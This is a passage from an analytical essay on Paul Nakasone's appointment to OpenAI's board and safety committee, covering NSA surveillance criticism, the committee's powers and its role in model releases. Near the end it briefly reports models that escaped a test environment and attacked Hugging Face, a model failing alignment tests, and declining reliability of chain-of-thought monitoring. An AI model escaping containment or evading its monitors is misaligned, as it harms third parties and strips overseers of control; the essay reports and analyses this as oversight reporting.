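The January policy change is more useful evidence than the later contract because it shows that OpenAI already wanted national security work when it chose a general for its board. But wanting defence customers is also a reason to improve security, since supplying the Pentagon makes a company a more attractive target for foreign spies.

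The later hires also had different jobs. Mulligan, Baker, Ball and Driscoll all took posts dealing with government, where the main skill is knowing how Washington works. OpenAI has also recruited former officials for more ordinary corporate work. According to McKay's *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team with High-Profile Former Government Officials*, in 2024 OpenAI made Aaron Chatterji, formerly chief economist at the Commerce Department, its own chief economist, and Scott Schools, a former senior Justice Department official, its chief compliance officer. Counting everyone at OpenAI with a government past would therefore overstate the lobbying effort.

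Driscoll left after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which makes it harder to explain choosing him as simple flattery. A company that wanted only to please the Pentagon's current leadership could have made a safer choice.

### Amazon's general and OpenAI's rivals

Amazon had made a similar choice in September 2020, when it appointed Keith Alexander to its board. Alexander led the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and was the first head of Cyber Command. At the time, Amazon was in court over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which had gone to Microsoft. The Pentagon cancelled that contract in 2021. That year the NSA chose Amazon for a separate cloud contract, also worth up to $10 billion. After Microsoft protested, the agency reviewed its decision and chose Amazon again.

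The NSA awarded Amazon billions after Alexander, a former director of the agency, joined the company's board. That sequence could suggest a motive for his appointment, but Amazon had been running cloud services for the CIA since 2013, which is a more obvious reason for the NSA to choose it. Alexander had also been out of government for six years when he joined Amazon's board, while Nakasone had been out for four months when he joined OpenAI's.

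Amazon, a publicly traded company, had to tell the securities regulator that it had appointed a general to its board, and did so in a brief filing. OpenAI was a private company and chose to issue a press release. That suggests it wanted people to notice the appointment, although it had also publicised its other new directors.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, has also recruited people with national security backgrounds, though it has not put a general on its board. In June 2025 Richard Fontaine, head of a Washington national security think tank, joined the trust that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, had worked on President Biden's National Security Council. In the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code*, Chhabra said that AI labs needed to work with the Defense Department on how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks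 on their own, might be used in war. Months before OpenAI's contract, Anthropic had also arranged to supply its models to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. By 2025, much of what looks like OpenAI's own strategy was common among the leading AI companies.

### What connected directors do for a company

The economists Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) found, in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, that when large US companies in the S&P 500 index announced the nomination of a politically connected director, their shares tended to do better than the wider market would predict. The sample ran from 1981 to 2005, and the benefit did not depend on which party held power, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication.

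Elections provide a cleaner test because they suddenly change the value of a board's connections without changing the board. According to Marketplace's *Political ties boost bottom lines* (2008), when the Supreme Court settled the 2000 election for George W. Bush, companies with former Republican lawmakers on their boards gained 4% on average, while those with Democrats fell. The effect was larger among government contractors.

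The same economists, Goldman, Rocholl and So, then studied government contracts directly in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), using the 1994 election, when Republicans won both houses of Congress. Companies with boards tied to Republicans received significantly more contracts afterwards, and those tied to Democrats received fewer, even after the economists controlled for industry.

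*Surprise Election for Trump Connections* (Child, Massoud and colleagues, 2020) examines S&P 500 companies that already had ties to Trump when he unexpectedly won in 2016. These companies had not sought a connection to a president, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that ambitious firms choose connected directors. The connected firms had better returns around the election, and after the inauguration they received more contracts and faced fewer unfavourable regulatory actions. The regulatory result matters for OpenAI because a looser rule on releasing models could be worth far more to it than the Pentagon's $2 million.

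The study closest to Nakasone's case is *Bringing home the bacon* (2023), which counts former government officials of any party on the boards of S&P 500 companies from 2017 to 2020. It found that companies with such directors won more government contracts. Four years of data make it hard to tell whether the directors or the contracts came first, since a company that expects government work has good reason to recruit people who understand it.

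None of these samples included a company like OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares in 2024 and had hardly begun selling to the military. Most of the research also concerns ties to one party, while Nakasone's appeal rested on his service under presidents of both. The studies show that boards can reasonably expect some benefit from a well-connected director, but they do not show how much OpenAI gained from appointing him.

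### What a retired general may do

Federal law limits the most direct way Nakasone could have helped. A 2017 law bars three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after they retire. The ban covers calls and meetings with its officials, and background work meant for use in them. A separate criminal statute bars senior officials from trying to influence their former agency for a year after they leave, and permanently bars them from representing anyone else to the government on specific matters they handled in office.

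Nakasone left his command in February 2024, so the two-year ban covered both the June 2025 contract and Cyber Command's October 2025 agreement. When The Washington Times (2025) called him "a facilitator for collaboration between the spies and AI makers" in June 2025, he could not legally lobby the Pentagon for OpenAI's business. He could still give general advice and speak in public. He could also talk to members of Congress about matters he had not handled, because the ban concerns the executive branch.

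The appointment could work as a signal without any of these contacts. Officials could read about it in the newspaper and think better of OpenAI, and no lobbying rule covers that. The limits therefore count against the suspicion that Nakasone was appointed to secretly promote OpenAI to officials, but they do little to weaken the claim that OpenAI wanted to be associated with his name.

The security explanation is compatible with that claim, because this audience would be impressed only by someone with real expertise. Warner's praise rested on Nakasone's standing in the security community and his knowledge of cybersecurity, elections and China. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, later made a similar choice when it gave a committee seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led alignment work at the company. The foundation highlighted his "government experience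 spanning two administrations", although his technical work alone would have justified the appointment. The two motives are especially hard to separate in Nakasone's case, because the people in Washington whom OpenAI might have wanted to impress were also among the best judges of his competence.

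## The case that the appointment tied OpenAI to US surveillance

The career that impressed senators alarmed people who had spent years opposing the NSA's interception of communications.

### Snowden's two posts

On June 14, 2024, Edward Snowden, who leaked a large set of NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, wrote on X that OpenAI had "gone full mask-off" and told people never to trust the company or its products. He wrote that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director to a board, but did not state it, and called the choice a betrayal of "the rights of every person on Earth". He offered no evidence, but the post carried weight because his leaks had revealed the agency's secret activities to the public.

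In a post the next day, he warned that combining AI with two decades of mass surveillance data would put "truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few", according to The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*. Quitting ChatGPT would not protect people from an AI system that searches records the government collected years ago.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, similarly expected "mass population surveillance" to be AI's biggest application, and said this gave the appointment "some solid logic", according to Windows Central's *Edward Snowden labels OpenAI's new board appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal"*. Green was guessing at OpenAI's future market and did not allege a betrayal. A company that expected surveillance customers would want a director they knew.

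Snowden disliked OpenAI well before it appointed Nakasone. According to Roytburg, he attacked the company at a conference in April 2023 for refusing the public access to its training data and model weights. Part of Nakasone's job on the committee was to help keep those weights secret, so the two men would have disagreed about OpenAI's security even if Nakasone had never worked for the NSA.

### The agency's record

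In March 2013 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Under oath, Clapper said no, and when pressed added "not wittingly". Snowden's documents proved him wrong a few months later. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) retells the exchange to explain why critics distrust official promises that depend on a word like "intentionally".

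Nakasone became director five years after that, so the episode is evidence about the agency and not about how he ran it. During his own tenure, in 2023, he issued a directive that told the agency's signals intelligence staff to treat all people with "dignity and respect" but also allowed them to collect communications in bulk when they judged this necessary for an approved intelligence priority. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future compared the directive to the CIA promising to waterboard people with dignity and respect, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI appoints former NSA head Paul Nakasone to its board* (2024). Greer was reacting to the directive, not to his appointment to OpenAI's board, but the remark shows how little privacy campaigners trust rules that the NSA writes for itself.

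### The internet records the NSA bought

The most damaging document is a signed letter from Nakasone, dated December 11, 2023, which Wyden (2024) later published. In it, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought "netflow" data about Americans' internet use. Netflow records show which computers connected to each other and when, but not the content of their communications. The NSA bought records of traffic that stayed within the United States as well as traffic with one end abroad.

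Nakasone also wrote that the NSA did not buy location data from phones or cars that it knew to be in the United States, and that it used technical filters to reduce what it gathered about Americans. He said the agency complied with the Constitution and the law, and that netflow was critical to protecting the companies that supply the military.

Wyden objected that the government would need a court order to demand such records from a communications company, and that buying them let it avoid asking a judge. He argued that the records, even without the content of any communications, can identify people who have contacted a suicide hotline or an online clinic that prescribes abortion pills. Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief at the time, replied that he knew of no law requiring a court order for information that companies and foreign adversaries could also buy. Both men may have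 been right about the law, since Wyden was partly objecting to this gap in it.

The secrecy harmed the agency's reputation more than the purchases alone would have. The Defense Department told Senator Ron Wyden about the purchases in March 2021. That May he asked the department to clear the information for publication, and it refused, although the information was unclassified. He got it released only after blocking the nomination of Nakasone's successor, Timothy Haugh, according to his office's *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records* (2024). The documents came out on January 25, 2024, eight days before Nakasone left the NSA and less than five months before he joined OpenAI's board.

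Techdirt's *Well, That's Everyone* called the letter an admission of domestic surveillance and noted that its firm denials concerned only location data. Security specialists were less shocked by the purchases. One said in a CNN report, carried by the television station KEYT, that netflow helps antivirus software catch malware and helps banks detect card fraud. The NSA was far from the only agency buying data. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023), written by a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, describes a report by advisers to the director of national intelligence, which found that intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

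### Nakasone's defence of Section 702

Critics also point to Nakasone's long campaign for Section 702, the law that lets the government compel communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In January 2023 he told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, that the law was "irreplaceable", according to NSA's *GEN Nakasone Engages in FISA Section 702 Forum* (2023). He credited it with exposing foreign ransomware attacks on American infrastructure and helping the operation against the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. That December he called Section 702 "the most important authority that we utilize day in, day out", Federal Times (2023) reported.

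While he was NSA director, Nakasone wrote a *Washington Post* article praising Congress for creating "a sensible way to work with U.S. technology companies" whose services terrorists were exploiting. DailyAI observed that he now helps govern a U.S. technology company, OpenAI.

Nakasone continued to defend Section 702 after he joined OpenAI's board. In the spring of 2026, he urged Congress in *Avoiding Another 9/11* to renew it "cleanly", without new restrictions. He wrote that it allows targeted rather than bulk collection, that all three branches of government oversee it, and that he had relied on it daily for nearly six years.

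By then Nakasone's argument about oversight was harder to defend. Wyden (2026) wrote in a letter to fellow members of Congress that the court supervising the programme had found "major compliance problems" a month earlier. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said the Trump administration had gutted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to which Nakasone had made his argument in 2023, and had closed the FBI office that checked compliance.

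Most of the safeguards Nakasone described protect Americans. The law bars the agencies from targeting them, although the programme still collects their emails and calls when they communicate with a foreign target, according to CBS News' *NSA director pushes Congress to renew surveillance powers*. These limits protect a ChatGPT user in Brazil or Germany much less, and that user's position better explains why Snowden wrote of "every person on Earth" than an American's does.

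### The replies of June 2024

OpenAI had answered part of the charge before anyone made it, by presenting Nakasone as a defender of networks and of its customers' data. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) described him as "now retired", and he had taken no orders from the government since February. As a director, he also had a legal duty of loyalty to OpenAI, which he would plainly break by passing its customers' messages to a former employer.

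The reply about protecting networks is weaker than it looks, because defending networks can involve watching the traffic of people who have done nothing wrong. When Nakasone justified buying Americans' internet records, he gave the example that they helped to protect military suppliers. Experience in defence is therefore not evidence that someone will be reluctant to collect data.

Snowden's "only one reason" could mean several things, and how well the other replies answer the critics depends on which of them the critics are alleging. Nakasone's seat might give the NSA a way to get users' data. It might make the board more willing to cooperate with the government. It might help agencies use OpenAI's models to analyse messages they have already intercepted. Or it might lose OpenAI its users' trust, whether or not any of that happens.

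### A channel for users' data

DailyAI asked what would happen to ChatGPT users if one of Nakasone's former colleagues "calls in a favor". Directors normally see reports, not customer records, so to hand over conversations Nakasone would have to persuade employees to export them or obtain access that no director needs, and then keep everyone involved quiet.

The NSA would also have to prefer a favour from Nakasone to the methods it already has. The 2013 documents showed that it was obtaining data from the largest American internet companies through legal orders, without the help of former directors on their boards. A favour would be slower and riskier than an order, and it could ruin Nakasone if it came out.

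Proof of this version of the charge would probably be access logs with unexplained exports, testimony from an OpenAI employee, a leaked agency document, or a criminal case in which prosecutors had chats they could not account for. The lack of such proof is only mildly reassuring, since the people involved would hide it, though Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA does not always keep large secrets. The replies about retirement and a director's duties are strongest against this version, which is also the least plausible.

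### A more cooperative board

A board can help the government without breaking any law. A company that receives a broad demand for data can comply at once, ask the agency to narrow it, or fight it in court. It can also volunteer information about threats and choose which agencies to sell to. The critics would be right only if Nakasone's presence shifted some of those decisions towards the government, perhaps just because the other directors defer to him on national security.

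When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, telecommunications companies had to decide whether to keep cooperating with surveillance. Senator Mark Warner said they were "so far" still allowing the agencies to conduct surveillance on their networks, according to Fortune (2026). A board facing such a decision would listen carefully to a colleague who had called the law "indispensable" only weeks earlier.

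The best evidence would be board minutes or votes, or a comparison of how often OpenAI contested government demands before and after June 2024. Without these, critics have to argue from the company's conduct. In February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, just after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed because Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of its technology that would refuse military requests as rarely as possible. This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, but the board's attitude would matter in deciding how to respond to such a request.

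It is difficult to trace any of this to Nakasone. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use before he arrived, and Altman announced the 2026 agreement himself. Anthropic, which had no general on its board, also wanted intelligence work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said during the dispute that the company supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" (quoted by the journalist Jack Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*).

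Poulson also asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to reduce a real or perceived conflict of interest over Nakasone before it won its agreement with Cyber Command, and what limits it set on US requests to wiretap non-Americans. The company answered neither question.

The replies made in 2024 hardly address this part of the case. A director who believes that helping US intelligence serves humanity can vote for it in good faith without breaching any duty to OpenAI. Retirement ended the NSA's authority over Nakasone but did not change his opinions. In October 2026 he publicly backed reorganising the agency around AI, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026).

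### Models that read intercepted messages

Snowden's second post concerned what the government could do with data it already had. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had explained the reasoning six months earlier on his blog, Schneier on Security (2023). He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which finds out what they say. The internet made surveillance cheap because computers could gather and store records. Spying stayed expensive because people had to listen to conversations and understand them. A language model can do that for millions of conversations at once and answer questions about them. Schneier (2026) made the same case in a law journal article, *AI and Spying*.

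Wolfie Christl, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, raised a similar concern about data that governments buy, warning that the risks grow when agencies feed it into "opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems", according to Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026). The netflow records mentioned in Nakasone's letter are an obvious example of data that agencies could use this way.

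OpenAI would be involved in US surveillance only if an intelligence agency got the company's models, by contract or through another supplier, and used them on intercepted or purchased data. A contract, a list of approved uses or an official statement could show this. Nakasone would be responsible only if he had also helped bring it about, which a contract alone would not show.

OpenAI's public statements on surveillance are mixed. After an outcry over the February agreement, it added language barring the use of its tools for domestic surveillance, including surveillance with commercially acquired data. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the parties had not yet formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported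 it, and OpenAI did not publish the contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who cofounded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract included the NSA exclusion. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place".

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency sought access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. At the time, the agency was taking a leading part in the government's voluntary testing programme, and testing a model for dangers is different from using it to read intercepted mail. The official did not name the companies taking part.

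Public events have made this the most credible of the possible harms, but Nakasone may be the least important part of it. Agencies can buy from several companies. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, which lists questions for Congress to ask about AI before renewing Section 702, takes its title from Anthropic's model. Nakasone's duties to OpenAI do not prevent such sales if the board thinks they are good business, and the NSA can use the same model for both defensive work and interception.

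### The loss of users' trust

OpenAI could lose trust without handing over any data if people knew about the appointment, disliked it and changed what they did. The best test would be surveys taken before and after June 2024, along with figures on cancelled accounts and lost business customers.

Usage figures give little sign that the appointment had a large effect. At the end of August 2024, eleven weeks after Nakasone joined, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November. But people may have become more careful about what they typed without leaving the service, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about a medical problem but uses it for other things still counts as a weekly user.

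Users reacted more visibly in 2026. On February 28, the day after Altman announced the Pentagon agreement, uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose 295% from the previous day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's app climbed to the top of the charts. OpenAI changed the contract that Monday. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, described the company as on the defensive, with current and former employees joining the criticism. The one-day rise does not show what share of users left. Users were also reacting to a contract, which is easier to see as a threat than a board appointment. But the weekend did show that some customers will leave over suspected surveillance, and that OpenAI takes notice when they do.

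None of the 2024 replies can fully repair this kind of damage, because they reassure only people who already believe the company. The appointment also gave critics a ready explanation for whatever came later. When Poulson wrote about the Cyber Command agreement, he named Nakasone in his first sentence. OpenAI could have reduced the suspicion in June 2024 by promising that Nakasone would take no part in decisions about government demands for users' data, but its announcement did not include that promise.

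## What the committee can do and what it is known to have done

The three readings of Nakasone's appointment, that it matters to OpenAI's security, to officials in Washington or to the NSA, all assume that the committee has some power over the company. On paper, its authority has grown twice since May 2024, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee can stop the release of a model. How the committee uses that authority is mostly secret.

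### From advice to the power to delay

At first the committee could only make recommendations, which the board was free to reject. In September 2024 it gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI also announced that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that members would receive regular reports on models in development and in use. Members would also approve a new framework defining when a model was fit to launch.

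OpenAI wrote, however, that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat, so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a model by itself. A resolution that the board adopted on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement, sets out the committee's powers and may settle the question, but OpenAI had still not published it two years later.

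### What California and Delaware obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed transferring its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and done charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Its board would have lost control of the company, so a safety committee of that board would have had nothing to oversee.

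The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed neither to object to its recapitalization plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware reviewed the plan for a year with her own lawyers and financial adviser. In October 2025, she and Rob Bonta of California accepted a revised version in which the nonprofit kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. In return, OpenAI made commitments to each of them, several of which concern the committee.

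In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would stay with the nonprofit and that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to delay because the company has to request approval, so the committee doesn't have to notice a problem in time to intervene. The attorney general must receive a copy of the contract and any important amendment.

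Outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends, because the contract is not public and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as "safety and security". The phrase must cover the launch of a powerful model, but it is unclear whether it covers the February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, asked the company to say whether the committee had seen that agreement.

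OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and which safeguards each risk level requires. A model that stays below the framework's thresholds, or has the required safeguards, can normally be released, but another clause of the memorandum lets the committee demand further precautions, "up to and including halting the release". This power is useful because thresholds can only cover dangers that someone anticipated. For example, a chatbot that worsened its users' mental health might pass every test for weapons and hacking. Kolter has said that such harms fall within the committee's remit.

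The attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but on these issues OpenAI's directors may not weigh, for example, how much money a delay would cost the company.

This rule is less strict in practice than it sounds, because directors can treat making money as part of the mission. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. He could then vote against a delay partly for commercial reasons and still say he had considered only the mission. An attorney general would find that hard to disprove without detailed minutes.

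The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The memorandum names Kolter as chair. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive whatever information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety.

OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. These terms protect the committee from being quietly abolished, but they do much less to make its members use their powers. The attorneys general could in principle step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

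### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's other three members, Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman, sat on both boards. They therefore helped direct the business that the committee was meant to check, and could outvote Kolter, its chair, if the committee decides by majority.

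The nonprofit's strongest means of restraining a reckless company is its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Because the same people sit on both boards, they would largely be removing themselves if they used it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors turned out to be loyal mainly to the company.

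The mission-only rule binds Nakasone on safety in both roles, which is legally simple but harder in practice. As a director of the company, he might approve a budget that depends on an autumn launch. If he hears evidence against that launch a few days later as a member of the committee, he is supposed to disregard the budget. The company's shareholders can also remove Nakasone, but not Kolter, by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

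Even a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board has some reason to favour speed. The nonprofit held 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners feared this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. They are not on the committee, but the full board helps oversee launches.

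The shared directors must attend annual training on their separate duties, including when they must set the company's interests aside. The company's own chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers.

The one advantage of shared membership is that the company's directors hear early about products, spending and deadlines, while a committee of outsiders only might learn of a launch when it was nearly ready. But Kolter gets much of the same information through his right to attend the company's meetings, without being one of its directors. The attorneys general could have asked for the same arrangement for every member, but instead asked for one more nonprofit-only director within a year.

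### One release, step by step

When OpenAI wants to put a new model in ChatGPT, its staff first run automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, these tests measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher risk tier. A model in the top tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

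A single test may understate what a model can do, because users often find ways to improve its performance later. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. The committee takes no part in the testing and depends on staff to choose tests that would reveal a danger and to run them thoroughly enough.

If the scores look worrying or staff doubt them, staff gather more evidence from specialists who try to make the model misbehave, and sometimes from outside testers. OpenAI calls the final judgement "holistic", so it doesn't rest on any one score. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning.

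That record is probably the most useful thing committee members could read, because it contains an argument they can challenge. But it comes from people who work for a company that wants to launch the model, and the Safety Advisory Group's members have careers there.

Company leaders now brief the committee, and this is when it depends on them most. A briefing can leave out a tester's doubts without saying anything false, so the members have to know what to ask. Their backgrounds help, since Kolter knows how a model's safeguards fail and Nakasone knows how an attacker would try to steal a model. But they are part-time directors of a company with thousands of employees, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them.

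The committee's members may ask for more data, demand extra safeguards, or delay or stop a model's release. After a launch they receive reports on how the model behaves in use, and the company writes these too.

A procedure that centres on launches can also come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes between containing models during research, using them inside the company and releasing them to the public, and a model can do damage at any of these stages. The models that broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 included some that OpenAI had not released. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could insist on approving risky tests and training runs. It is unknown whether it does so, or whether anyone told it about the containment failures that preceded the attack, though OpenAI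 later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

### Two formal delays

The committee's earliest known review was of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In September 2024 the company said that the committee had examined the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI had released a preview of the model on September 12, three days before the board adopted the resolution on the committee's powers, so the review probably took place while the committee could only advise. OpenAI did not say whether the members had asked for any changes.

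For more than a year afterwards, the public learned almost nothing about what the committee had done. In an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He said that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers it already had.

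On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in the case that Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had brought over the company's change of structure. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

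Kolter's trial testimony is the best evidence that the committee does something. Lying would have been a crime, and the habit he described of asking for data is what an outsider would expect from an academic in charge of a review. His testimony also counters the suspicion that the committee approves whatever it receives.

It leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why. A formal request could have been for three days to finish a report or three months to fix a serious fault. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they found hard to accept. The memorandum gives the committee a right to *require* precautions, but Kolter spoke both times of *requesting* delays. As long as managers agree to each request, it will remain unclear what would happen if they refused.

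Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony in the same trial that worried the campaigners. Lawyers asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the nonprofit does no research, but he did not mention that it has a committee whose whole purpose is to check whether the company ensures safety.

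### The Astra decisions

The hardest question the committee has faced was probably about Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of Astra's development and tightened restrictions on testing it because of security concerns. The company had concluded that Astra might reach the "critical" level in hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

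When OpenAI last revised the framework, in April 2025, it left out the safeguards for critical models and promised to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before OpenAI had made the update. On August 18 OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run.

On September 1, OpenAI officials told reporters that Astra needed extra safety measures before its launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). Astra could find more security flaws than any model OpenAI then offered to the public. The company planned to release Astra broadly but reserve its full hacking capabilities for a limited group of testers, Fried (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful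 cyber capabilities*.

No known statement describes the committee's part in clearing Astra. There was no finished standard for a critical model, so the members would have had to judge whether limited access and improvised safeguards were enough. The clause that lets them stop a model regardless of thresholds was made for such a case. This was also the subject Nakasone understood best, since he had commanded people who did the work Astra could now do by itself. He could have had more influence on this decision than on any other since he joined, but there is no public evidence of how he used it.

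Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Jain's role in explaining the decision suggests that managers stopped the release themselves, before or without an order from the committee, although Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can delay a release just by asking questions. If the managers did act alone, they deserve credit for the decision, but it is little evidence of how the committee works.

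### The staff the committee depends on

The quality of the committee's briefings depends on the people who prepare them, and OpenAI changed those people and their teams during 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), adding that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

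Both sides describe specialists in different subjects working under one head of safety, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. The new arrangement makes Jain more important to the committee, because she may be the only person who can tell its members how the separate risks combine. The head of safety systems, another natural source of information for the committee, had left the company in July.

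In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had studied how to detect models that work against their developers.

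The letter gives their side of the dispute, and the accusations they answer may not match OpenAI's formal reasons for dismissing them. They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had worked closely with outside groups. According to the letter, this was within the scope of their jobs, and the company was still writing its rules for such contacts at the time. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked IT to remove that access but it had failed to, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody had raised it with them.

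An employer may dismiss people for mishandling confidential material, but outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to do so without seeing its evidence. The effect on the remaining staff is easier to judge. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if people can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

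According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work on monitoring with board members as well as executives. If so, at least some directors had been hearing directly from a researcher outside formal briefings. The letter does not claim that OpenAI fired him for this. But Leopold Aschenbrenner had also gone to directors and later lost his job, and a cautious employee who knows both stories may decide not to contact directors.

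The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. They also asked it not to go ahead with anything that makes models harder to monitor. At present, staff can often catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Korbak had studied why this method had become less reliable in Astra-class models. The committee could refuse to release a model that is harder to monitor. It is not known to have replied to the researchers.

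### Assessors inside the company

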